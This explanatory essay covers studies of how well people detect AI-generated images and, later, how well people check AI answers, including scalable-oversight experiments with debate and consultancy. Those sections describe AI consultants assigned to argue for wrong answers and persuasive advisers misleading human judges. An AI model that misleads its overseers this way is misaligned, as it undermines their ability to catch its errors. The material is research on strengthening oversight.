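Reports on whether people can spot generated media usually give a single percentage. *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Das's late-2026 analysis for Epoch AI, estimates that American adults spot about 71% of images from early versions of the generator Midjourney and 54% of images from models released since 2025. The decline may well be real, but such a figure depends on the images as much as on the people, and choosing different images can change it by far more than the 17 points between these two.

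### The headline figures

Das's figures cover only generated images, so they don't measure how often people mistake real photographs for generated ones. If people mistook 30% of real photographs for generated ones, their accuracy on an even mix of the two would be 62%.

In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analysed an online Microsoft quiz in which over 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgements and were right 62% of the time. They did best on pictures of people and worst on landscapes. According to TechSpot, faces from older generative adversarial networks still fooled about 55% of viewers, so newer generators don't always produce images that are harder to spot.

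The 54% average in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* comes from 120 pictures chosen to be difficult. The author gave Midjourney the captions of real photographs as prompts, ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results. The author argues that people who post fakes also pick their best ones. That is reasonable for a careful forger, but it means the average reflects how well people judge Midjourney's best output rather than its typical output.

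For *As Good as a Coin Toss*, 1,276 people judged whether images, audio and video were authentic or synthetic in a survey designed to resemble a news feed. They were right 51.2% of the time, with averages from 49.4% for images to 54.5% for videos with sound. They correctly identified 64.6% of the authentic items but only 38.8% of the synthetic ones. Among images, faces were the hardest (46.6%) and landscapes the easiest (54.7%), the reverse of the Microsoft result. The two studies used different images, and neither order looks like a general rule about which images are harder to judge.

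Other averages don't fit a simple decline over time. In *Seeing is not always believing* (2023), people recognised about 56% of generated images, which is close to Das's figure for models released since 2025. Yet Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, found an average accuracy of 85.2% among 1,664 people who each judged 20 portraits. The fakes came from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3, both available in July 2025. Kim and Kim warn that their result shows only that people did well on this set of portraits, not that people have improved.

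### From 32% to 99% in one study

The best evidence on what produces the averages comes from *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025). The study collected 749,828 judgements from 50,444 people through a public website. The main part of the experiment used 450 generated images and 149 real photographs, with about 900 judgements per image. With that many judgements, an image's average has a standard error of less than two percentage points, so chance explains very little of the difference between images.

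The share of people who judged an image correctly ranged from 32% to 99% for generated images and from 28% to 92% for real ones. The averages were 76% and 74%, but the researchers had first dropped every image that more than 90% of people judged correctly, which removed 68 generated images and 4 real ones. If the 68 averaged 94%, keeping them would have raised the average for generated images to about 79%.

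Kamali and colleagues conclude that people do better on more complex scenes. Their averages support this only in part:

| Scene | Generated images recognised | Real photographs recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Portrait | 72.7% | 71.1% |
| One person, full length | 77.2% | 75.5% |
| Posed group | 76.2% | 76.7% |
| Candid group | 73.4% | 74.8% |

Portraits are the hardest in both columns, perhaps because a blurred background leaves less to inspect and because photographers often retouch real portraits. But the researchers class candid groups as the most complex scenes, and people recognised fake ones hardly more often than fake portraits. The 90% cut-off may hide part of the effect. The researchers struggled to generate anything but portraits without obvious faults, so the images they dropped were probably mostly full-length pictures and groups.

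Visible faults help people spot generated images only if people notice them. The researchers marked the faults in 218 images that fewer than 80% of people had judged correctly. Objects that couldn't work as shown, such as a tennis racket with slack strings, appeared in 59% of these images, but only 21% of participants' comments mentioned such faults. Faults in bodies, such as malformed fingers, appeared in 51% of the images and 61% of the comments. The comparison is loose because the comments also covered easier images. One picture had visible faults in a woman's hand, her face, a table and the wall panels, yet only 38% of people judged it correctly. The researchers knew that the images were generated, which makes faults much easier to find.

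### How long people look

After a person's first five images, the website randomly chose how long to show each later image. People recognised 72% of generated images after one second, 77% after five, 80% after ten and 82% after twenty. Accuracy on real photographs levelled off at 77% after five seconds. This may be because a longer look can reveal a fault in a fake, whereas a real photograph has no similar feature that proves it is real.

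For some images, accuracy changed much more than average with viewing time. In the paper's most extreme example, 27% of people recognised a fake after one second and 70% did after twenty. Under the "most raters wrong" rule, this image is hard after one second and easy after twenty. The gap would be wider if five people voted. If their errors were independent, the majority would recognise the fake 13% of the time after one second of viewing and 84% of the time after twenty.

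Kamali and colleagues also report that the share of generated images "identified below random chance" fell from 43% after one second of viewing to 17% after twenty. The 43% probably includes images that averaged slightly above 50% but had too few answers to rule out guessing. If it included only images that averaged below 50%, the others would need to average roughly 95% to bring the overall average to 72%, which is implausible.

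Random assignment matters here because people who choose their own viewing time tend to spend longer on the images they find difficult. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) set no time limit and found that accuracy fell from 72% for the fastest fifth of answers to 61% for the slowest. In the 120-image test, which also had no limit, slower answers were more accurate. Neither pattern shows what would happen if the same person looked at the same image for longer, but the experiment by Kamali and colleagues does.

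### How much picking good fakes matters

Kamali and colleagues chose their 450 fakes from more than 3,000. To measure the effect of this selection, they took 39 of the chosen images and generated at least 11 new ones from each prompt, without selecting among them. The chosen image was harder to recognise as fake than the average new one for 35 of the 39 prompts, and the chosen images were harder than 84% of all the new ones.

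The gain from picking was 31 percentage points for chosen images that people had recognised 30% to 50% of the time, but 4 points for those recognised more than 80% of the time. Regression to the mean would produce much of this pattern, because the hardest images are partly lucky results from their prompts, and new images from the same prompts will usually be easier to recognise. The average gain for each generator is a better guide to the effect of picking. It was 8 points for Midjourney, 17 for Stable Diffusion and 19 for Firefly.

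Difficulty also depended partly on the prompt. People's accuracy on a chosen image had a correlation of 0.53 with their average accuracy on new images from the same prompt. A prompt for a family photo with an astronaut and two toddlers kept producing obvious fakes, while one for a simple portrait of a female professor kept producing convincing ones.

Selecting only a generator's best output can therefore lower an average by about as much as the 17-point difference between Das's two groups of models. Readers comparing two studies should check whether the researchers used all of a generator's output or only the best.

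Kamali and colleagues concluded in 2025 that having to select images by hand limits how fast anyone can produce convincing fakes. That limit seems to have weakened since. Tan and colleagues kept the first valid image for every prompt, and people still missed about half of the fakes from the best generators.

### The same people at 50% and 88%

Tan and colleagues studied photographs of the kind people submit in insurance claims and consumer disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. They collected 200 real photographs, had a language model describe each one, and gave the descriptions to six image generators. Then 136 people without forensic training each judged ten real and ten generated images. They were right 64.8% of the time, excluding the 5% of answers that were "unsure".

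| Generator | Fakes recognised |
|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% |

All six generators were in use at the time, and each received essentially the same prompts. A researcher who had used only the two easiest generators would have reported that people recognise 88% of fakes, compared with 50% for only the two hardest. The same people would have recognised 71% if the easiest pair had supplied 55% of the fakes and the hardest pair the rest, and 54% if the easiest pair had supplied only 11%. Two careful studies can therefore accurately report 71% and 54% for equally able people because they used different mixes of generators.

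Kim and Kim found a smaller difference between generators. People using phones recognised 88% of the portraits from Imagen 3 and 80% of those from ChatGPT-4o. On computers, the figures were 92% and 83%.

The next table compares six studies. The values of d′ (sensitivity) are rough because they come from pooled rates.

| Study | Generated items recognised | Authentic items recognised | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
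| *Seeing is not always believing* | 56% | 67% | 0.6 |
| Kamali and colleagues | 76% | 74% | 1.3 |
| *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* | 52% | 56% | 0.2 |
| *As Good as a Coin Toss* | 39% | 65% | 0.1 |
| Tan and colleagues | 65% | 64% | 0.8 |
| Kim and Kim | 85% | 86% | 2.1 |

These differences are too large to come from people's general ability alone, although the participants did differ. Kim and Kim recruited volunteers through social media and gave them four practice images with the answers, which probably helped.

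These points don't rule out the decline that Das reports. Das and Tan et al. both find that people catch only about half of the fakes from some recent models. But the average for a group as broad as "models released since 2025" depends on which models the researcher includes and how many images come from each.

### Images after sharing and re-photographing

Most studies use clean image files, but people often see images that have been compressed by messaging apps or photographed from a screen. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* tested both conditions. The researchers sent some images through platforms such as WhatsApp and Instagram two to six times. They "re-digitised" others by printing and scanning them or by photographing them on paper, a screen or a projection. One group of participants judged everyday scenes, and the other judged high-stakes ones such as wars,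 disasters and political events.

| Images | Fakes recognised | Real images wrongly flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday, original | 65% | 18% | 1.3 |
| Everyday, re-shared | 47% | 28% | 0.5 |
| Everyday, re-digitised | 42% | 17% | 0.8 |
| High-stakes, original | 46% | 16% | 0.9 |
| High-stakes, re-shared | 23% | 21% | 0.1 |
| High-stakes, re-digitised | 29% | 35% | −0.2 |

Re-sharing removed nearly all of people's ability to distinguish real from fake in high-stakes scenes. Each row has only 20 fakes and 20 real images, so differences of a few points mean little. But the drop from 46% to 23% is probably too large to be explained by which images were chosen.

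The gap between everyday and high-stakes scenes is harder to interpret. The high-stakes fakes all came from two fairly recent generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1. The everyday collection also included fakes from much older generators, such as ProGAN, so some of the gap could be due to the generators rather than the scenes.

Participants then saw a few labelled examples and took the test again. Their accuracy rose from 65% to 73% on everyday scenes and from 55% to 65% on high-stakes ones. No comparison group repeated the test without the examples, and the second round seems to have used the same images, so practice may explain part of the gain.

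The participants' own accounts of their bias were misleading. When asked what they choose if they can't decide, 89% of the high-stakes group said "AI-generated". Yet in the first round the group gave that answer only about 28% of the time, although half the images were generated. Researchers should calculate response bias from how people classify the images instead of asking them about it.

### Does an average near chance mean that people cannot tell?

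An overall average of 54% can come from a mixture of misleading images and easy ones, so it doesn't show that nobody could tell any of the images apart. If nobody could, every image's average would be close to the rate at which people guess, and every person's score would be close to 50%.

The 120-image test fits neither condition. The averages for single images varied far more than guessing would produce, and people's scores varied too. If everyone had the same ability, scores on 20 images would have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The actual figure was 14, which implies real differences between sessions with a standard deviation of 8 or 9 points. On that estimate, about one session in six came from someone whose true accuracy on these images was above 62%. So "we are not able to identify AI-generated images" is too strong a title, even for a set chosen to be difficult.

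People's ability to spot generated media can vary widely. In the study by Kim and Kim, accuracy among phone users fell by 0.6 percentage points per year of age, or about 24 points between the ages of 20 and 60. Among computer users it fell by only 9 points over the same range, although few older people used computers. Professional artists outscored crowd workers on generated art, and some frequent users of language models are very good at recognising generated text.

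High individual scores need to be interpreted as carefully as low averages. Kamali and colleagues report that 34% of people got at least nine of their first ten images right, compared with the 1% expected from guessing. This is strong evidence that people can often tell generated images from real ones, but much weaker evidence that a third of people are experts, because about a quarter would get nine or ten right even if everyone had a true accuracy of 75%.

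Judging people by whether they recognise more than 50% of fakes can also understate their ability. Tan and colleagues describe performance on the two hardest generators as indistinguishable from chance because people recognised 48.5% and 51.0% of the fakes. But the same people called only 35.8% of real photographs synthetic, so they were about 13 points more likely to flag an image from Gemini-3-Pro-Image than a real photograph. With roughly 200 answers per generator, this difference is unlikely to be luck, though it reflects only a weak ability to tell the two apart (a d′ of about 0.3).

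The pessimistic conclusion has better support in the results for re-shared images of high-stakes scenes and in *As Good as a Coin Toss*, where people called 39% of synthetic items and 35% of authentic ones synthetic. But this evidence covers only what people can see or hear in the item itself. Participants in the news-feed survey saw no captions or comments and could not look up a source, as the paper acknowledges.

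### What this means for human review

An organisation that relies on people to check images should test its own reviewers rather than take their error rate from a published average. The test should use the kinds of image they receive, in the same condition, and report results separately for each generator. It also needs real images, to measure false alarms. In the earlier example of 10,000 submissions with 100 fakes, reviewers with the error rates Tan and colleagues measured would catch about 65 fakes and wrongly flag about 3,500 real photographs.

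The type of image affects which mistake people are more likely to make. Tan and colleagues found that people rejected 51% of real receipts and missed 29% of fake ones. With photographs of damaged electronics, they rejected 31% of real ones and missed 43% of fakes. People distinguished real from fake about equally well in both cases (d′ of about 0.5 and 0.7), so the main difference was how suspicious they were. An insurer could warn reviewers that odd-looking receipts are often real, but the same warning would do harm if reviewers applied it to photographs of broken phones.

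Some improvements take little time or effort. Reviewers should have at least ten to twenty seconds per image, and they should ask for the original file when they have only a forwarded copy or a photograph of a screen. Training can also help. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, half an hour of training raised the accuracy of 32 analysts by 9 percentage points. Most of the gain came from real images, on which they improved by 14 points, so the training would reduce false accusations more than it would missed fakes.

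Reviewers' confidence can help decide which images need another check. In the legal-evidence study, accuracy rose from about 30% at a confidence rating of 2 out of 7 to 82% at 7. Sending the less confident judgements to a specialist would catch many errors. But people were still wrong about 18% of the time when completely certain, so an important decision shouldn't rest on one reviewer's confident opinion. Tan and colleagues recommend combining trained reviewers with automated screening and records of where an image came from. Those records are especially useful for the most convincing fakes, because they don't depend on anyone noticing a fault in the picture.

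## What item difficulty shows about checking AI answers

People who use AI systems often care more about whether an answer is right than whether a machine produced it. When they judge correctness, each item is a question paired with a proposed answer. The same question can appear in both easy and hard items, because an absurd wrong answer is easier to reject than a plausible one.

### Where people miss a model's errors

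In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models fail where people expect them to and whether people notice the failures. They tested 32 models released from 2020 to 2023, including GPT-4, on five kinds of task.

| Task | What the model had to do | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add numbers of up to 100 digits | Number of carries |
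| Anagrams | Unscramble words of 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters |
| Geography | Name the largest city within a given distance of another | How little known the city is |
| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic science to GPQA | People's own judgements |
| Reworking text | For example, shorten two talks in an agenda and shift the rest | Length of the text and amount of change |

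In a first survey, the researchers asked people how hard such questions were. They used the answers to choose a difficulty measure for most of the tasks and to convert every measure to a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 means that people would expect half the population to fail. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored 35, unscrambling "ngiotuq" scored 50, and unscrambling "elmtweoascnednkg" scored 97.

Unlike an item average, these scores describe expected rather than actual failures. For most tasks they also depend only on a feature of the question, so every seven-letter anagram gets the same score. Chance variation among a few raters therefore doesn't affect the scores, but common and rare words of the same length count as equally hard.

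The models made more errors on harder items, as people would expect, but they also failed on some very easy ones. GPT-4 outperformed its predecessor mainly on items of medium or high difficulty. The newer models declined to answer much less often than the early ones and gave plausible wrong answers instead.

In a second survey, people marked each of the models' outputs as correct, incorrect or avoidant (the model had not really answered), or said they were unsure. The dangerous mistake is to accept a wrong answer. If a model is wrong on a share e of the items at some level of difficulty, and people accept a share m of those wrong answers, then e × m of its answers at that level are errors that nobody catches. If e is 20% and m is 50%, one answer in ten is an uncaught error.

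Zhou and colleagues looked for a "safe operating region", a range of difficulty in which the model rarely errs and people rarely miss its errors. They found one only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams, where people can check an answer easily. On the other tasks, people accepted too many wrong answers even when the question looked easy. They could tell which questions were hard, but they still weren't suspicious enough of the answers.

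Geography has no safe region, perhaps partly because the task contains few questions that people would call easy. The three geography examples in the paper all score above 91.

The results are now mainly of historical interest for understanding models. Zhou and colleagues left out models that use tools or reason at length, as current models do. Most of their participants were non-experts, and a chemist would presumably catch more errors in chemistry. The survey of checkers is also dated, because m depends on the kind of error people see, and newer models make different errors.

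### Solving and checking

The anagrams show why the average difficulty of solving an item can be a poor guide to how hard its answer is to check. Few people would expect to unscramble "elmtweoascnednkg". But if a model proposes "acknowledgements", a patient ten-year-old can confirm it by crossing off the 16 letters.

Other questions are nearly as hard to check as to solve. One geography question asks for the largest city less than 98 km from Altea, in Spain. To confirm an answer, the checker has to make sure no larger city is within that distance, which is most of the work of finding the answer. Rejecting a wrong answer can be much quicker, because finding one larger city within that distance is enough. Long additions fall somewhere in between. Confirming a sum means doing it again, but checking the last digits catches some mistakes.

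A researcher who wants items that are hard to check therefore has to measure checking directly. This requires giving checkers both right and wrong answers and reporting the results for each separately. Suppose that 90% of a model's answers are right, and a checker accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The checker is correct 78% of the time and catches 60% of the errors. Someone who accepts every answer without reading it is correct 90% of the time but catches no errors.

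Recent work in physics suggests that AI errors are becoming harder to spot. For *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues collected 50 unpublished research problems, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. The weaker AI agents made some mistakes that an expert would spot at once, such as using formulas for five-dimensional space in a four-dimensional problem. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 of the 50, and its errors were subtler. In one case, it took its starting values from a related paper instead of using the ones in the question.

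*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar slip by another recent model, GPT-5.6-Sol. Asked for the sum of three numbers, the model correctly found them to be 48, 16 and 128 in all four attempts, but each time added 1/48, 1/16 and 1/128 instead. A checker who followed the physics line by line could easily miss this, but would probably catch it by rereading the question.

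So e has fallen a great deal since GPT-4, but m may have risen for the errors that remain. Measuring m is also becoming harder. GPT-6 Astra, the best agent in the test by Chandra and colleagues, failed on one problem in 50. At that rate, researchers would need about 5,000 problems with reliable reference labels to collect 100 wrong answers, and their estimate of m would still have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

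### Dividing the work by the AI's confidence

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested a system in which an AI rater judges most items and people judge those where its confidence is low. The items were 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and their majority vote became the reference label.

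The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that searched the web, quoted evidence and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs, and took the majority verdict of the rest. The rater's confidence was the share of those remaining runs that agreed with the majority, so it could range from 50% to 100%.

Separately, 475 people recruited online judged the same sentences without help, giving about 5.5 ratings per sentence. Individual ratings were 75.1% accurate. The table compares the majority vote with the AI. Its last column is calculated from the other two.

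| Judge | All 1,918 sentences | 280 with AI confidence of 62% or less | Other 1,638 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (majority vote) | 80.6% | 71.3% | 82% |
| AI rater | 87.7% | 60.5% | 92% |
| People on the 280, AI on the rest | 89.3% | 71.3% | 92% |

The 280 sentences are a hard set, chosen because the AI was uncertain about them. People also did worse on them, but lost only 11 points while the AI lost 32. Dividing the work helps because of this difference. People's ratings played no part in choosing the 280, so their 71.3% isn't affected by regression to the mean.

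The gain over the AI alone is 1.6 points, or about 30 sentences. This is probably a little too high, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge, because they chose the 62% cut-off from among those that worked best on these same sentences. However, a range of other cut-offs below 74% also beat the AI alone, so the choice of cut-off is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

The researchers then gave new groups of people nine kinds of help from the AI rater and compared them with an unaided group. Three of these conditions show the main pattern on the 280 sentences.

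| What people saw | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.) People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts tended to follow them, which helped when the AI was right and did serious harm when it was wrong. Quoted evidence alone also helped when the AI was right, but did no harm when it was wrong. Showing two opposing AI arguments did not help, and accuracy was 64.9%.

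The benefit of quoted evidence is plausible but not very secure. Its p-value was 0.023, while a strict correction for comparing nine kinds of help would require about 0.006 or lower. In a follow-up with more ratings per sentence, the majority vote of people with evidence was 84.5% accurate on the 280 sentences, which raised the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%. But people who had already taken part could join this round, and it had no unaided group for comparison.

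Practice probably explains some of that improvement. In a later round with the same pool of people, unaided individuals were 82.7% accurate over all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Quoted evidence no longer improved accuracy, and seeing the AI's full output with its verdicts and confidence reduced it. Difficulty scores for checking can therefore go out of date within one study as the raters learn the task.

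### Hard questions as a stand-in for harder ones

Unaided people could judge most of those sentences correctly. Oversight researchers also study cases where the checker couldn't find the answer alone, and they often use a hard set as a stand-in for such cases. In a debate, two experts or AI systems argue for different answers, and a less informed judge picks one. Several debate experiments used the hard questions from QuALITY, which most people had answered wrongly under a time limit.

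The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words and asked them to choose between two answers to a question about it. Quotations chosen by writers who had read the whole story made the workers more accurate. Adding a written argument for each answer did not clearly improve accuracy further.

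The arguments in that experiment included no rebuttals, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added them in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* and allowed up to five minutes per judgement. Judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with only the story and quotations, and 72.2% of the time when they also had arguments and rebuttals. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest a benefit.

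Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a better result with a different set-up. Their judges saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. The software marked the quotations as genuine, and judges could ask questions and decide when to stop. Most of the human debaters came from a university debating team.

The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge talks to a single expert who argues for the right answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise. Assigning experts to defend wrong answers also solves the problem of finding enough of them.

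| Expert | Judges right after debate | Judges right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

With human experts, debate had a ten-point advantage over consultancy, but the 95% interval is wide, from about 0 to 20 points, because there were only 154 debates and 96 consultancies. With GPT-4 there was no real difference. GPT-4 argued unconvincingly for wrong answers, misleading judges 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human consultants.

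The difficulty in this experiment came mostly from hiding the story from the judge. Almost any question about a story is hard for somebody who hasn't read it, and in 91% of the debates the judge started between 45% and 55% sure of either answer. The QuALITY label instead helped the researchers avoid questions that one well-chosen quotation would settle, and from the remaining questions they kept only those that needed more than a sentence or two of context.

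Later studies with language models as debaters found results consistent with those for human experts. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. Recchia and colleagues note that judges in that study also agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate. A method that relies on one persuasive adviser could therefore get worse as models improve.

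Results are weaker when the debaters have no hidden text to quote. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Among those with mainstream views about COVID-19, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after a consultancy. People with sceptical views showed similar patterns under both methods.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a much newer debater, Claude Opus 4.5. The debates were about scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, but consultancy made almost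 no difference, with accuracy at 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

This result is encouraging but weaker than it sounds. The percentages fit 38 right answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it, and 53 out of 92 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 47% to 67%. If the debate had only made people doubt their beliefs and guess, accuracy would still have risen from 41% to about 50%, which is more than half of the gain. The consultancy group started at 51%, so guessing would not have raised its accuracy.

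Debate also had mixed results when language models were the judges. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) had tested weaker models as judges on a wide range of tasks. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly unless the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

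Debate has worked best so far when the debaters can quote a source that the judge trusts. This fits the distinction between solving and checking, because a judge who can't answer the whole question can still check a quotation. A non-expert judging an argument about mirror life has much less to check.

### Questions that nobody can settle

A serious objection to using any hard set in this way is that it cannot include the questions that worry oversight researchers most, those on which an AI system knows more than every available expert. Every item needs a reference label, so somebody must already know the answer.

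Defenders of the method reply that it tests a gap in knowledge, which can exist at any level. If debate helps people who haven't read a story do nearly as well as people who have, it has conveyed the missing knowledge without an expert's help. Debate might then also help experts judge a system that knows more than they do.

That is a reasonable argument for running the experiments, but it assumes that the two gaps are similar. A debater can quote the facts that a judge who hasn't read a story needs, but a judge without ten years of physics training may not be able to follow the argument however many facts it contains. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment covers only the first kind of gap, and that some debates could become too complex for any judge.

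Researchers can test part of the analogy by widening the gap in ability and seeing whether the method still works. The human debaters in the QuALITY experiment were more skilled than GPT-4. Debate improved from 78% with GPT-4 to 84% with the human debaters, while consultancy fell from 80% to 74%. Supporters of debate hope for this pattern, although either change could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes less favourable evidence from a 2025 study of oversight in four games, including debate. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method did worse as the overseen system grew stronger.

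The labels are also becoming less reliable for the hardest problems. When Chandra and colleagues first graded GPT-6 Astra's answers to their physics problems, they marked several correct answers wrong because the reference solutions contained subtle errors. After the experts who supplied the problems found and corrected these errors, the model's final score was 49 out of 50.

Ansari and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale when physicists checked six physics benchmarks. Of 308 apparent errors by GPT-5.6-Sol, the physicists attributed only 19 to the model. Another 95 were right answers that the marking program had rejected. The remaining 194, about ten times the number of model errors, came from faulty questions or wrong reference answers.

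The corrected scores need to be read with care because they depend on which questions were checked for faults. On the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the researchers removed 86 of 202 questions as faulty. They had looked for faults only among questions that the model had missed in every attempt of an earlier run. Removing 86 questions that a model always misses would raise a score of 47% to about 82% without any change in its answers. The 86 may all have deserved removal, but faulty questions that the model happened to get "right" stayed in. The result on CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems about the physics of materials, is more convincing because the physicists reviewed every question, repaired 29 and dropped only one. The score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

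When a question's label is wrong, a test of oversight marks judges down for correctly siding with the AI and gives them credit for accepting the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues asked their debaters about labeling problems and estimated that even a perfect judge would score only about 92.5% on their questions, mostly because some answers were arguable.

However, the physics problems show that experts can sometimes settle a question they have already got wrong. They could recognise the right answer once a disagreement made them look again. A hard set can therefore include problems somewhat harder than its authors could solve unaided.

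When labels are built this way, experts could revise an answer because a model's mistaken solution persuaded them. The mistake would then become the official answer, and the test would reward overseers for being fooled by it. A safer procedure is to have a second expert derive the answer without seeing the model's solution, as the physicists did for CritPt, one of the six benchmarks. Researchers should also recheck a random sample of the items on which the model and the label agree, because the two may share a mistake. This takes a lot of expert time when each problem requires a day of work, and Jain and colleagues expect reliable expert labels to become harder to collect as AI systems improve.
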